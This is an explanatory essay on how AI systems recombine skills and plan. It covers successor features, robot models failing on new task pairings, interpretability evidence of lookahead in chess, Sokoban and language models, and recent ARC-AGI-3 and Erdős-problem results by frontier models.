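
Because the system repeats its comparison at every step, it can begin with one policy and continue with another. Researchers call this stitching. Barreto and colleagues illustrate it with a commuter who knows three routes from home to the office. One goes through café A, another through café B, and a third, longer one through a park, then café A, then café B.

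Today the commuter cares about good coffee and good food, and somewhat more about keeping the journey short. The direct route through café A has the highest value, so she sets off on it. At café A she compares the routes again, and the rest of the park route has the highest value, so she continues to café B. She ends up on the best route for her preferences, though she had never travelled the whole route before and didn't plan it when she left home. If she had never learned the park route, she would not go from café A to café B, because no stored policy would connect them.

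Stitching can also happen during learning. Q-learning, a standard method for learning values, updates them after each step by the formula

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + η [r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

where r is the reward, s′ is the next situation, and η controls how far each experience shifts the stored value. The important part is "max", which takes the highest value among the actions available in the next situation.

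Suppose a robot has records of two trips. On the first, it went from the kitchen to the hall to the study and received no reward. On the second, it went from the bedroom to the hall to the garden and received a reward of 1. As the robot learns from these records, the value of going from the hall to the garden rises to 1. The value of going from the kitchen to the hall then rises to 0.9 (with γ = 0.9), because the formula uses the best action in the hall regardless of which trip it came from. If the robot starts in the kitchen, it will now go to the hall and then to the garden, a route that appears in neither record.

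Imitation learning trains a network to reproduce the recorded action in each situation. The records contain one trip from the hall to the study and one from the hall to the garden, and nothing in the training favours the garden. If the network's input includes where the trip began, the robot will go to the study, as it did on the recorded trip from the kitchen. Keeping only the successful trips doesn't help, because that removes the only record that starts in the kitchen. If the network ignores how the robot reached the hall, the robot may still take the new route by chance, but value learning makes it prefer that route.

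Value learning works here only if the two trips pass through a situation that the network represents similarly both times. It can also spread an error if the network overestimates an action that the records barely cover, because the formula always takes the highest estimate.

### Robot models on new combinations of skills

Vision-language-action models take camera images and a written instruction and produce a robot's movements. Developers often adapt them to a particular robot by fine-tuning them on demonstrations, a form of imitation. *Same Scene, Different Task* (Yang, Na and colleagues, 2026) found that several of these models usually fail in the recipe case, in which the instruction names every step, though they should manage at least that case.

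Four publicly released models had already learned six pick-and-place tasks in a simulated kitchen, such as putting a wine bottle on a rack or a bowl on a stove. They were then tested on five new pairings of the same objects and places, such as putting the wine bottle on the stove. The models' average success rates were 89% to 97% on the six practised tasks, but 51%, 20%, 3% and 2% on the new pairings. Success also varied widely between the new pairings. The model that averaged 20% put the cream cheese on the plate 88% of the time but almost never managed most of the others.

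In 38% of its attempts at new pairings of object and destination, the best model, π0.5, completed a practised task with the right object but the wrong destination. In one trial, it picked up the wine bottle as instructed but then put it on the rack, as in a demonstration. When it received an empty instruction, it sometimes carried out a practised task.

Yang and colleagues attribute part of this to a vision shortcut, in which the model relies on the image and largely ignores the instruction. All six tasks began from similar scenes, so the opening image couldn't have identified the task. But once the gripper held the wine bottle, the demonstrations always continued to the cabinet or the rack. Some attempts failed earlier because the robot never grasped the object.

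Their proposed fix, CRAFT, changes the training by pairing an image from a demonstration with an instruction for a combination that nobody demonstrated. This new pair has no recorded movement, but other demonstrations show the skill that the instruction calls for at that moment. The model forms two internal summaries, one of the skill it needs and one of the scene. CRAFT combines the skill summary from the new pair with the scene summary from a real demonstration of that skill, and trains the model to produce the movement in that demonstration. The model thus learns to work out the required skill from the instruction even when the image suggests another.

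The main tests used coloured cubes and plates. The demonstrations showed cubes going only onto plates of the same colour, and the new tasks mixed the colours. A harder version added a third step, pressing a coloured button. The table gives success rates on the new combinations for π0.5, its predecessor π0, and GR00T N1.7, another robot model.

| Training method | Two steps: π0.5 | π0 | GR00T | Three steps: π0.5 | π0 | GR00T |
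| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary fine-tuning of the whole model | 8% | 3% | 1% | 1% | 0% | 1% |
| Giving the instruction more influence | 67% | 7% | 5% | 22% | 1% | 2% |
| Training and running one skill at a time | 26% | 13% | 13% | 6% | 0% | 2% |
| CRAFT | 84% | 64% | 72% | 63% | 41% | 32% |

Running one skill at a time removes the need to work out which skill comes next, but it still failed on most attempts. A likely reason is that the robot has to begin the second skill in a situation its demonstrations never showed, such as holding a yellow cube above a green plate. CRAFT needed altered instructions that changed the current skill as well as ones that changed only a later skill. With only the first kind, π0.5 scored 15% on the two-step tasks.

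Demonstrations in which colours always match are an extreme case. They fit the rule "use the plate that matches the cube" as well as they fit the instructions, so a model could learn either one. The same ambiguity arose with modules that never appear together in training. More varied demonstrations might remove much of the problem without a new method, although the kitchen models were trained on demonstrations of the bowl going to three different places and still did badly on new pairings.

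On a real robot arm, CRAFT raised success on mixed colours from 9 to 43 out of 60 attempts, while both versions succeeded in 19 of 20 attempts on matching colours. In all these tests, the order of the steps was fixed and the demonstrations covered every skill. Yang and colleagues describe other repairs that create the missing examples, such as by generating attempts at new combinations and training on the successful ones.

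### Between a heuristic and consequentialist reasoning

The robot at the junction chooses a corridor by comparing four numbers. It doesn't search, and it has no representation of what lies along either corridor. But unlike a robot that follows a fixed heuristic, it goes right because going right leads to coffee without mail. If the goal changes to mail without coffee, the values under the mail policy become 0.7 for going left and 0.5 for going right, and the robot goes left without further learning.

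This partly fits the definition of consequentialist reasoning. The robot compares predicted consequences, but only the amounts of the listed features that would follow if it took one step and then kept to an old policy. The prediction also needn't match what happens. For example, the commuter left home because of the value of the direct route through café A, but then took a better route that she hadn't evaluated. Barreto and colleagues say that the method corresponds "in some sense" to planning with whole policies as the units, whereas in a later article they call successor features a middle ground between having a model of the world and having none.

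The method is a partial counterexample to the claim that handling new situations requires general means-ends reasoning. The system behaves competently for goals it never practised, and it can use the same stored predictions to pursue opposite goals equally well. A defender of the claim can fairly reply that the system still selects actions by their consequences, and that only the goal was new. The method also makes a network's internals harder to interpret. Researchers have looked for simulated moves inside game-playing networks, but a network without any could still choose actions using stored predictions of their results.

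### Where stored predictions run out

The method adapts quickly to new goals but not to changes in how the world works. If someone locks a door in the right-hand corridor, the robot still predicts 0.7 coffee until experience corrects it. A system with a model of the building could change one fact, that the door is locked, and work out the rest. Because successor features combine the effects of many steps into a few totals, one change in the world can make many stored predictions wrong at once, as Carvalho and colleagues note.

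A goal may also depend on something that isn't among the features. If someone asks for coffee without noise, a robot that has only tracked coffee and mail has no prediction about noise to weight. *Transfer in Deep Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Features and Generalised Policy Improvement* (Barreto, Borsa and colleagues, 2018) proves a limit on the loss in performance for such goals, but the limit grows with the part of the reward that the features leave out. Even a goal that depends only on the listed features may not be a weighted sum of them. No weights for coffee and mail can express "bring me one or the other, but not both", because if each is worth 1 alone, the two together are worth 2. The system would need a separate feature for the combination.

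Barreto and colleagues show that the rewards of earlier tasks can serve as features, so developers don't have to write the list by hand. They report good results on new tasks in a three-dimensional world that the agent saw through a camera. *Does Zero shot Reinforcement Learning Exist* compares several ways of learning features from experience, many of which gave inconsistent results. The best, called forward-backward representations, reached 85% of the performance of agents trained with the reward for each task. It needed a good collection of past experience to reach that level, so the problem of coverage remains.

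Other goals require behaviour unlike that of any old policy, even though the features describe the goal perfectly. Each prediction assumes that a single old policy takes over after the next step, so if every old policy soon does something bad, every predicted outcome is poor. *Learning to Compose Skills* (Sahni, Tejani and colleagues, 2017) describes a related problem in a game like Pac-Man. A controller that picked one trained skill at each step never learned to avoid two enemies at once, because escaping from one could mean running into the other.

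Sahni and colleagues instead trained a small extra network to merge the internal outputs of two skills. After training on similar tasks, it had some success with pairs of skills it hadn't been trained to merge, such as collecting blue objects while evading green ones. When first tested on evading two enemies and collecting a third object, it earned an average reward close to zero, though it improved quickly with further training. The researchers specified which skills to merge and what kind of combination the task required.

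The Option Keyboard extends successor features by letting the weights change from one situation to the next, so that a robot can seek coffee in one corridor and avoid people in another. The same stored policies can then produce far more kinds of behaviour. However, another learned policy must choose the weights in each situation, so the agent still faces a selection problem.

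## How a system finds the right combination

The policy that sets the Option Keyboard's weights does much the same job as whatever makes the kitchen robot warm milk when someone mentions a sore throat. Both must choose one course of action from a great many. Ten skills give a million possible six-step sequences (10⁶). Trying them all at one per second would take more than eleven days, and trying every twelve-step sequence at that rate would take about 32,000 years.

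A system can reduce the work by ignoring skills that don't make sense at a given stage. If only three of the ten make sense at each stage, 729 sequences of six steps remain. A system can also work from both ends. Three steps forward from the start give 1,000 partial sequences, and three steps back from the goal give about 1,000 more if ten skills could lead to each situation. The system then has to find a forward sequence and a backward sequence that reach the same situation.

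Researchers have found evidence that systems can find the right combination in three ways. A system can recognise the kind of task and recall a combination that suits it. It can use learned lookahead inside the network. Or it can search explicitly, either in its written reasoning or with the help of an outside program. Many systems seem to mix these methods, so it is most useful to ask how much each one contributes.

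### Recognising what a situation calls for

Chess is a good test of recognition because the strongest programs rely on search and almost every game soon reaches a position new to the player. In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) took 10 million games from Lichess and used Stockfish, which searches ahead, to estimate the chance of winning after each legal move. This produced about 15 billion estimates and would have taken one processor nearly 9,000 days. They then trained transformers with up to 270 million parameters to predict Stockfish's estimate from the board and the move alone.

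A program chooses a move by running the network once for each legal move, about 30 times per position, and picking the move with the highest predicted chance of winning. It never works out what the board will look like after the move. The network does the same job as the stored values in Q-learning, but it can also give values for positions it was not trained on.

The largest network reached a rating of 2895 in fast games against people on Lichess, which is grandmaster level. It also solved 95.4% of 10,000 chess puzzles, although only 1.33% of the starting positions had appeared in its training. The table compares it with Stockfish and with two systems that learned from games against themselves, AlphaZero and Leela Chess Zero. Those two use a tree search that follows the moves their network rates highly, evaluates the resulting positions, and spends most of its effort on the lines that look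 best.

| System | Tree search | Rating in a tournament between programs | Puzzles solved |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Largest network trained on Stockfish's estimates | No | 2299 | 95.4% |
| AlphaZero, move-choosing network only | No | 1777 | 56.1% |
| AlphaZero, 400 simulations per move | Yes | 2470 | 95.6% |
| Leela, move-choosing network only | No | 2292 | 88.6% |
| Leela, 400 simulations per move | Yes | 2858 | 99.6% |
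| Stockfish, 50 milliseconds per legal move | Yes | 2711 | 99.8% |

Recognition is enough for strong play here, but search still adds several hundred rating points. The network was also rated only 2299 against other programs on Lichess. Ruoss and colleagues suggest that people resign lost games while programs play on, and that programs punish the network's occasional tactical mistakes more severely than people do.

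The network also had trouble finishing games it was winning. It evaluates each position afresh, with no record of the line it was following, so it could switch between different ways of winning without completing any. To fix this, the researchers let Stockfish choose the move whenever the five best moves all seemed more than 99% certain to win. The network's rating against people therefore includes a little search by Stockfish.

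The network's skill came from Stockfish's searching, but the network doesn't necessarily search. A student who memorizes a good planner's answers can act well without planning, and a network can go further by learning patterns that give good answers in new cases. Something similar may be true of language models, since much of their training text comes from people who planned what they did. But a network without an outside search may still do something like search internally.

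Recognition can combine several general rules instead of using a separate rule for each situation. *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, a 2024 paper, argues that language models do arithmetic with a "bag of heuristics". It matches individual neurons with the rules they seem to follow. One neuron, for example, makes answers like "5", "05" and "005" more likely. Such rules could together produce a correct answer. For 47 + 38, if one rule supports numbers from 80 to 89 and another supports numbers that end in 5, only 85 gets support from both. Neither rule does the addition, but together they can handle sums that never occurred in training.

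A network can also represent a world state without searching over world states. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) cites earlier work on networks that learned to track the current board in the game Othello after training only on lists of moves. Tracking the board helps a network choose a legal move, but the network could track it without predicting any later board.

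### Lookahead in chess and Sokoban

Jenner and colleagues tested whether Leela's move-choosing network, which runs once per position, looks ahead. They used 22,500 chess puzzles that this network could solve and a weaker version could not, because simple heuristics were less likely to solve them. In one puzzle, White moves a knight to g6, a black pawn captures it, and White then checkmates with a rook move to h4. They wanted to know whether the network already represented the rook move when it chose the knight move.

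The network keeps a separate set of numbers for each of the 64 squares. The researchers ran it on a puzzle and on a slightly altered board where a different move was best, for example because of an extra piece. They then copied the numbers for one square from the altered run into the original run. Copying them for the square of White's later move (h4 in the example) had an unusually large effect, equivalent on average, in one of the middle layers, to reducing the probability of the correct first move from 50% to 13%. Apart from the square of the first move and the square that differed between the boards, no other square typically had even a third of this effect.

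They also found a component that often carries information from the square of the later move back to the square of the first move. They cut this link, which is a single number among about 1.5 million of its kind. In more than a tenth of the puzzles, the effect was at least as large as a fall from 50% to 18%. A simple formula applied to the network's internal numbers identified the later move 92% of the time, compared with 15% for an untrained network.

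This is good evidence of learned lookahead, but only along one line of play in difficult positions that the researchers selected. They didn't test whether the network compares several lines, which is closer to what search usually means. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) reports that the network does consider alternative sequences and can process information about positions up to seven moves ahead, though how far it looks depends heavily on the position.

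Leela's network, like the one trained on Stockfish's estimates, learned from the results of search, in this case tree search by an earlier version of Leela. Training on search results can therefore produce a network that does some lookahead of its own.

Even when lookahead works, it doesn't always determine the move. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, used a version of the logit lens to see which move Leela's network would choose if it stopped at each layer. They collected 8,648 puzzles in which the correct move appeared at a middle layer but the final layers replaced it. The network showed the signs of lookahead on these puzzles too. In 87% of them the correct move involved a sacrifice, and the final layers usually replaced that move with a quieter one.

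The researchers suspected that the network had learned to prefer safe play, which is sensible in most positions. When they adjusted its internal activity to weaken this preference, it solved 71.7% of the puzzles. A separate part of the same network, which estimates the chance of winning, had rated the position after the correct move more highly in 97% of the puzzles. So a heuristic led the network to play a different move from the one its own prediction favoured. Evidence that a system looks ahead therefore does not show that it acts on what it predicts.

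In the puzzle game Sokoban, the player pushes boxes onto marked squares but cannot pull them, so one careless push can make a level impossible. Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, studied a Sokoban agent that learned from reward, with no examples of search to imitate and no built-in model of what its actions do. They could read plans from its internal activity, and altering those plans changed what it did. The agent formed its plans in a way that strongly resembled a search from both ends, with many parts running at once. Reward alone can therefore lead a network to something close to search over world states, at least in a game where hasty moves can be irreversible.

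### Choosing a rhyme in advance

Language models also need a way to reach an ending that fits what came before. Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", Claude 3.5 Haiku continued with the rhyming line "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025) describes two ways to produce such a line. A model can improvise, choosing each word as it comes and looking for a rhyme only at the end, or it can plan, choosing "rabbit" first and then writing a line that leads to it.

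Anthropic researchers reported in 2025 that Claude planned ahead when writing a rhyming couplet. Representations of "rabbit" and "habit" were active before it began the second line, and altering them changed both the final word and the words leading up to it. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, define planning as requiring both effects. A representation of a later word must cause the model to produce that word (forward planning) and must also shape the preceding text so that the word fits (backward planning).

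Researchers tested Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, starting with a task that involves planning one word ahead. To complete "Someone who handles financial records is" with "accountant", a model has to write "an" first. The 14-billion-parameter model got "an" right more than 80% of the time, while the smallest models always chose "a". Switching off the internal features for the coming noun made correct uses of "an" less likely, and strengthening them helped models that had been getting it wrong.

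In rhyming couplets, the larger models had a rhyme to aim for but did little to prepare for it. The 14-billion-parameter model rhymed about 60% of the time, and changing its activity at the end of the first line switched it to a different rhyme in about 40% of cases. But the second line it then wrote made the new rhyme no easier to reach than the old second line did.

Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, found that a model's activity at the start of a couplet's second line may reveal the coming rhyme yet play no part in producing it. In the largest Qwen3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3 models they tested, a simple formula could recover the rhyme from the activity at the line break. They then replaced that activity with activity from a couplet with a different rhyme. Gemma 3, with 27 billion parameters, switched to the new rhyme in up to 63% of its attempts. The larger Qwen3 (32 billion) and Llama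 3 (70 billion) models almost never switched and continued to take the rhyme from the last word of the first line.

*What's the plan?* (2026) reports evidence of implicit planning in 23 open models, the smallest with 1 billion parameters, so the ability may not be rare. But it seems to be piecemeal. Hanna and Ameisen found different mechanisms for "an accountant" and for couplets, whereas a general-purpose search would handle both with one process. They think models first learn to plan in tasks that are common and important in their training.

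### How far a network can search in one pass

If we treat each world state as a point and each use of a skill as a link to another point, finding a combination of skills means finding a path. Researchers use this kind of problem to test whether transformers can learn to search. The transformer receives a list of links and must determine whether a path leads from one point to another.

Saparov and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search*, found that small transformers can learn to find paths between points if they train on the right mixture of examples. The network works on every point at once rather than trying one path at a time. It builds up the set of points reachable from each point, and each layer enlarges these sets by merging them. If point A leads to B and B leads to C, one merger adds C to A's set, and the next can double the distance again. The number of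 points covered therefore grows exponentially with the number of layers.

As the graphs got larger, however, the task became harder for the networks to learn. Neither adding parameters nor letting the networks search in written steps solved this. *Transformers Can Learn Connectivity in Some Graphs but Not Others* (2025) shows that the graph's layout matters too. Networks became almost perfect on grids but failed to generalize on sets of separate chains, perhaps because much of what a point connects to can be worked out from its position on a grid.

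The training examples can also determine whether a network learns to search or to use a shortcut. *Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity* (Ye, Fu and colleagues, 2025) proves that a simplified transformer with L layers can tell which points in a graph are connected if no two connected points are more than 3^L links apart, or 27 links for three layers. The network learned the correct method when most training graphs were within this limit, but graphs beyond it pushed the network towards a heuristic based on how many links each point has. Restricting training to graphs that the network could solve led ordinary transformers to learn the correct method too.

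These small networks were trained on one artificial task, so the results don't establish a limit for large language models. But they show that a network may learn a heuristic even when it could search, and that harder training examples can make this more likely.

### Searching in writing or with an outside program

A model that writes out its reasoning can try a step, write down the result, and go back if it is bad. Planning problems with precise rules are useful for studying this because a program can check every plan. Researchers usually write these problems in a formal language that lists the objects, the starting state, the goal, and the conditions and effects of each action.

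Some researchers disguise planning problems by replacing meaningful names with random ones, so that "stack block A on block B" might become "xq7 v2 k9". This doesn't affect a conventional planning program, because the states and possible plans stay the same. A model that relies on recognising familiar words should do worse.

In *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs*, Debnath, Adedigba and Mallipeddi (2026) gave Qwen 2.5, an older model with 72 billion parameters, the same 40 block-stacking problems repeatedly, replacing more and more of the predicate and action names with meaningless ones. Its success rate fell from 67.5% with ordinary names to 40% when all of these names were replaced. The exact size of the drop is uncertain because there were only 40 problems.

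Newer models do much better. In *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) created 360 new problems of eight kinds, some with hundreds of blocks, and tested the models on them without outside tools. The table shows how many problems the models solved and how many two conventional planners solved with 30 minutes per problem.

| System | Ordinary names | Disguised names |
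| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 233 | 203 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| LAMA (conventional planner) | 204 | 204 |
| Scorpion Maidu (conventional planner) | 234 | 234 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro solved only 14 fewer problems when they were disguised, and recognising the type of problem doesn't seem to explain this success. In its written reasoning, it regularly identified four of the eight kinds of problem from their structure alone, for example by recognising the box-pushing rules of Sokoban. But it solved seven fewer problems across those four kinds, and also seven fewer across the four it never identified.

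A correct plan doesn't show that a model searched for it. Corrêa and colleagues found that models mixed general problem-solving with methods specific to one kind of problem. In block-stacking problems, Gemini often used the well-known method of putting every block on the table and then building the required stacks from the bottom up. This method always works, for any number of blocks, and doesn't require comparing alternatives. Several models wrote correct plans of more than 200 steps, but a long plan can come from repeating a short method.

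An outside program can also search among candidates that a language model supplies. *GenePlan* (2026) uses a language model inside an evolutionary procedure to find plans that work for a whole class of problems. It averaged 0.91 on a score where 1 means matching the best plan, compared with 0.93 for a conventional planner with a 30-minute limit. Removing the meaningful names severely reduced the model's ability to write working solutions, so it seems to have relied on recognition to produce the candidates, even though a search selected among them.

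### Telling the answers apart

One test for general-purpose search is to change the goal, since *Searching for Search* points out that such a search has to take its target as an input. Someone can make a tree-search program try to get a knight to the corner instead of winning by changing how it scores positions. The network trained on Stockfish's estimates only predicts the chance of winning, so it can't take the new goal into account.

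However, adapting immediately to a new goal doesn't show that a system searches, because the robot that compared stored predictions about coffee and mail adapted this way without searching. A test that also changes the world, for example by locking a door, would distinguish that robot from a system that searches with an up-to-date model. Failing to adapt to a new goal doesn't rule out lookahead either, because a network may be able to look ahead only for the goal it was trained on.

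Investigators can also alter a suspected plan inside the network, as in the Sokoban and rhyme experiments. Reading information about the future from a network's activity is much weaker evidence of planning. Hanna and Ameisen give the example of a model that always writes 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. An investigator could predict many of its later numbers from its internal state, but the task requires no planning.

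Altering a system's represented goal gives convincing evidence of planning if it changes both the outcome and the steps leading to it. Suppose an investigator replaces the kitchen robot's representation of warm milk with one of cold juice. If the robot was planning, it should leave the stove off from the start. If it switches on the stove and only later reaches for the juice, the representation affected its choice of drink but not the earlier steps. Comparable changes elsewhere in the network help show whether the effect is specific to that representation, because almost any large enough disturbance will affect behaviour somehow.

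The remaining test is to vary how much computation the system can use. Looking up an answer takes a fixed amount of work, so extra computation shouldn't help, but a search can use it to examine more possibilities. The Sokoban agent began to benefit from extra computation at the stage of training when its internal plans appeared.

The results are harder to interpret when the extra computation could serve several purposes. Ruoss and colleagues compared chess networks of equal size but different depth. The network with two layers solved 55% of the puzzles and the one with sixteen solved 81%, but doubling the depth to 32 brought no gain. More layers allow both more steps of lookahead and more elaborate pattern recognition. Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote much more reasoning when the names were disguised, but some of that may have gone into keeping track of the strange names. A better test of whether it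 searches would be to limit its reasoning to different lengths on the same problems and check whether the extra text contains alternatives that it tries and rejects.

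## How new the tasks are that current systems solve

The strongest language models now win games they have never played and prove statements that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades. If they do this by recombining known skills, recombination can do much more than the experiments with strings and coloured cubes suggest. But a task can be less new to a model than it looks, and outsiders have few ways to check.

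### What counts as new

Outsiders can't inspect a commercial model's training data, so they can't check which combinations of skills the training covered. Even the developer would find it hard to search that data for every rewording of a problem or every use of a method.

Asking experts can't fully establish that a problem is unsolved, because they may not know of an existing solution. In October 2025, as SoylentNews reported, an OpenAI manager announced that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website that catalogues these problems, replied that "open" on his site meant only that he didn't know of a solution. GPT-5 had found solutions in papers that Bloom had missed.

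If a problem is truly unsolved, a model can't have memorized the answer, but it may still have learned the method. The solution might apply a standard method that nobody had thought to try, combine several known methods in a new way, or contain an idea that appears in no earlier work. Only the last would come close to a new primitive, and recognising one takes a specialist who knows the earlier work.

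The answer also depends on how finely we divide the skills, as it did with the whipped cream. Mathematicians can write proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check that every step follows from a small, fixed set of rules and axioms. At that scale, even the most original human proof is a recombination. So it is more useful to ask how large the familiar pieces were and how hard it was to find the arrangement.

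### ARC-AGI: familiar pieces in unfamiliar arrangements

The ARC-AGI tests are designed to control how new their tasks are. François Chollet published the first one in 2019 with the paper *On the Measure of Intelligence*. He argued that skill at a task is poor evidence of intelligence, because a developer can give a system that skill through enough practice or built-in knowledge. He defined intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills.

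In later talks, Chollet compared the world to a kaleidoscope, in which a few pieces of glass make endless patterns. On this view, an intelligent system extracts reusable pieces, which he thinks of as small programs, from its experience. When it meets a new situation, it assembles them into a new program. He thought that ordinary language models mostly retrieved stored programs and applied them to new inputs, which isn't enough when no stored program fits.

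Chollet therefore puts recombination at the centre of intelligence, but he still expects a system to search among possible programs, guided by learned intuitions about which are promising. This search needn't involve predicting states of the world, although the finished program might predict them.

A task in ARC-AGI-1 shows a few pairs of small coloured grids. In each pair, the same rule turns the first grid into the second, for example by filling every enclosed area with yellow. The solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. ARC-AGI-2, from 2025, has the same format but harder rules. Several rules may apply at once, a rule may depend on the context, or a shape may act as a symbol whose meaning the solver has to infer. Both versions give the solver all the information it needs at the start.

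ARC-AGI-3 replaces the grids with turn-based games that come without instructions. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, from ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the tests, lists four abilities the games require: exploring, building a model that predicts the effects of actions, working out the goal, and planning how to reach it. The games rely only on basic knowledge that people share, and people can solve all of them. They should therefore combine familiar pieces in new ways, which makes them a good test of the selection problem but a poor test of new primitives.

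GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI began releasing in September 2026, scored 62.7% on a set of games in ARC Prize's Standard harness and up to 99.9% on the same games in the Provider Adapter harness. The Standard harness treats every developer's model alike, and in it Astra could carry forward only the notes it chose to write. The Provider Adapter harness also kept Astra's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and condensed long conversations so that the model could reuse earlier work. The table shows how the scores varied with the amount of reasoning the testers requested.

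| Reasoning setting | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

The games were equally new in both harnesses, so newness can't explain the difference. Much of the shortfall in the Standard harness must come from the model losing track of what it had already worked out. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports the same effect in an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Keeping the reasoning and condensing the conversation let Sol finish all six levels of a game in which no leading model had got past the first level on the official leaderboard.

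Astra scored 62.7% with the Standard harness, a very large improvement over Sol's 7.8% with the same harness. Many news reports instead compared Sol's score with Astra's 99.9%, which is not a fair comparison because the two scores came from different harnesses, as TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* explains.

In the Provider Adapter harness at the maximum setting, Astra needed fewer actions than the median successful person on 96% of the levels it completed, and about half as many on average, so it wasn't winning by trying moves until something worked. The foundation had expected this kind of efficiency to keep distinguishing people from AI. It doesn't claim that Astra has general intelligence, and it notes that the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of the real world. Some of the games are also public, so a developer could train a model on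 games of the same general kind. Outsiders can't tell how much that contributed to Astra's results.

### Open problems in mathematics

An open mathematical problem is new in a stronger sense than a puzzle, because even the test's designers don't know the answer. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, asked Bloom to choose the most interesting and difficult of the 652 Erdős problems still open in August 2026, and he picked 68. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) tested whether five models could prove or disprove each statement in Lean. Each model had one attempt per problem, with a budget of $300 and 72 hours.

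According to Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), Astra solved two of the 68 problems and the other four models solved none. Astra disproved one statement with a counterexample in 15 hours and proved another in 16. All the unsuccessful attempts ran out of budget.

The score probably understates how many of these problems Astra could solve on paper, because a proof in Lean can't cite a known theorem that nobody has written in Lean. When an OpenAI model settled a different Erdős problem earlier in the year, its written proof was 18 pages, but the Lean version had 1.2 million lines, mainly because it had to derive one deep result from scratch.

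Epoch also made further attempts with larger budgets and different set-ups, and Astra solved three more problems. All the attempts together cost over $220,000. Astra solved the original two problems every time, in six attempts at one and four at the other. It solved each of the other three only once or twice in three or four attempts, so luck mattered for the problems at the edge of its ability. Even with the extra attempts, it solved none of the remaining problems, which made up most of the set.

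Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) records that people and AI systems had solved a combined 17 of the 68 problems by October 29. Many of the solutions came from the 722 manuscripts, covering 372 groups of results, that OpenAI published on October 6. A model that OpenAI had not released produced all of them.

*On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) gives the main figures. OpenAI set the model about 4,000 problems, so the 372 results amount to about 9%. OpenAI claims that 63% of the results are full solutions and that another 27% solve special cases. Only 21% are counterexamples, and most of the others prove or disprove general statements in some other way. The 9% isn't exactly a success rate, because OpenAI published only results that it considered significant (*OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*, International Business Times).

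The results have not all been fully checked. Leech and colleagues found that 42% came with a complete Lean proof. Lean guarantees that a proof establishes the statement in the file, but someone still has to confirm that the statement matches the original problem, and nobody had done so when Leech and colleagues wrote. Within a day, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error and revised 14 others, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI's AI solving problems that stumped researchers*. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*, citing Retraction Watch, reports that a company representative said OpenAI had published about half the results without full verification.

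Earlier that autumn, OpenAI had released a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, as a paper and a Lean proof. A team at Cambridge then showed that the Lean proof doesn't correspond to the argument in the paper. The team's leader, Anders Hansen, believes the Lean code does contain a solution, but a different one from the paper's. The Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports this and three further claims from October 26. OpenAI released the proofs for two of them but withheld the third, a 1,147-page proof concerning the mathematical basis of particle physics, while a committee of physicists decided what to do with it.

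The exact number of problems solved is uncertain, but the Lean proofs make it very unlikely that the whole result is mistaken. If nobody had written these solutions before, they could not have been in any model's training data.

### Known techniques and new ideas

Mathematicians mostly describe the results they have had time to study as new combinations of known techniques. The clearest early case was the Erdős problem with the 18-page proof. It asks how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Erdős thought no arrangement of points could do much better than a certain kind of grid, but OpenAI's model disproved this in May 2026.

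Bloom, who read the model's full output, thought it succeeded by persisting with approaches that people would have dismissed. He credited "superhuman levels of patience" and knowledge of a vast range of techniques, in a passage that Marcus quotes in *Checking the math behind OpenAI and Anthropic’s latest headlines*. Most people who worked on the problem had shared Erdős's belief and tried to prove it, so few had looked hard for a counterexample. An Ars Technica article that SoylentNews republished similarly concludes that the model cleverly combined ideas from several fields without introducing a new technique.

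Ten mathematical results that OpenAI announced in August show that work can seem newer at first than it is. One answers a long-standing question about groups, mathematical structures that describe symmetry. It stunned Francesco Fournier-Facio, a specialist at Cambridge, until he and his colleagues traced its key step to two papers from 2016 and 2019. Andreas Thom, who co-wrote the later paper, called the combination "creative and at the same time elementary". Another result improves the best estimate of how tightly balls can fill a space with very many dimensions. It depends on an argument that Stephen Miller and a collaborator published in 2016, and Miller accused OpenAI of research misconduct for presenting the argument without credit. Scientific American's *OpenAI’s latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say* concludes from these cases that the model's strength is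 patience in assembling pieces.

These are successful examples of recombination. The model had to find two relevant papers among hundreds of thousands, recognize that one could supply what the other lacked, and combine them correctly. This is the selection problem on a very large scale, and the specialists who knew one or both papers hadn't solved it.

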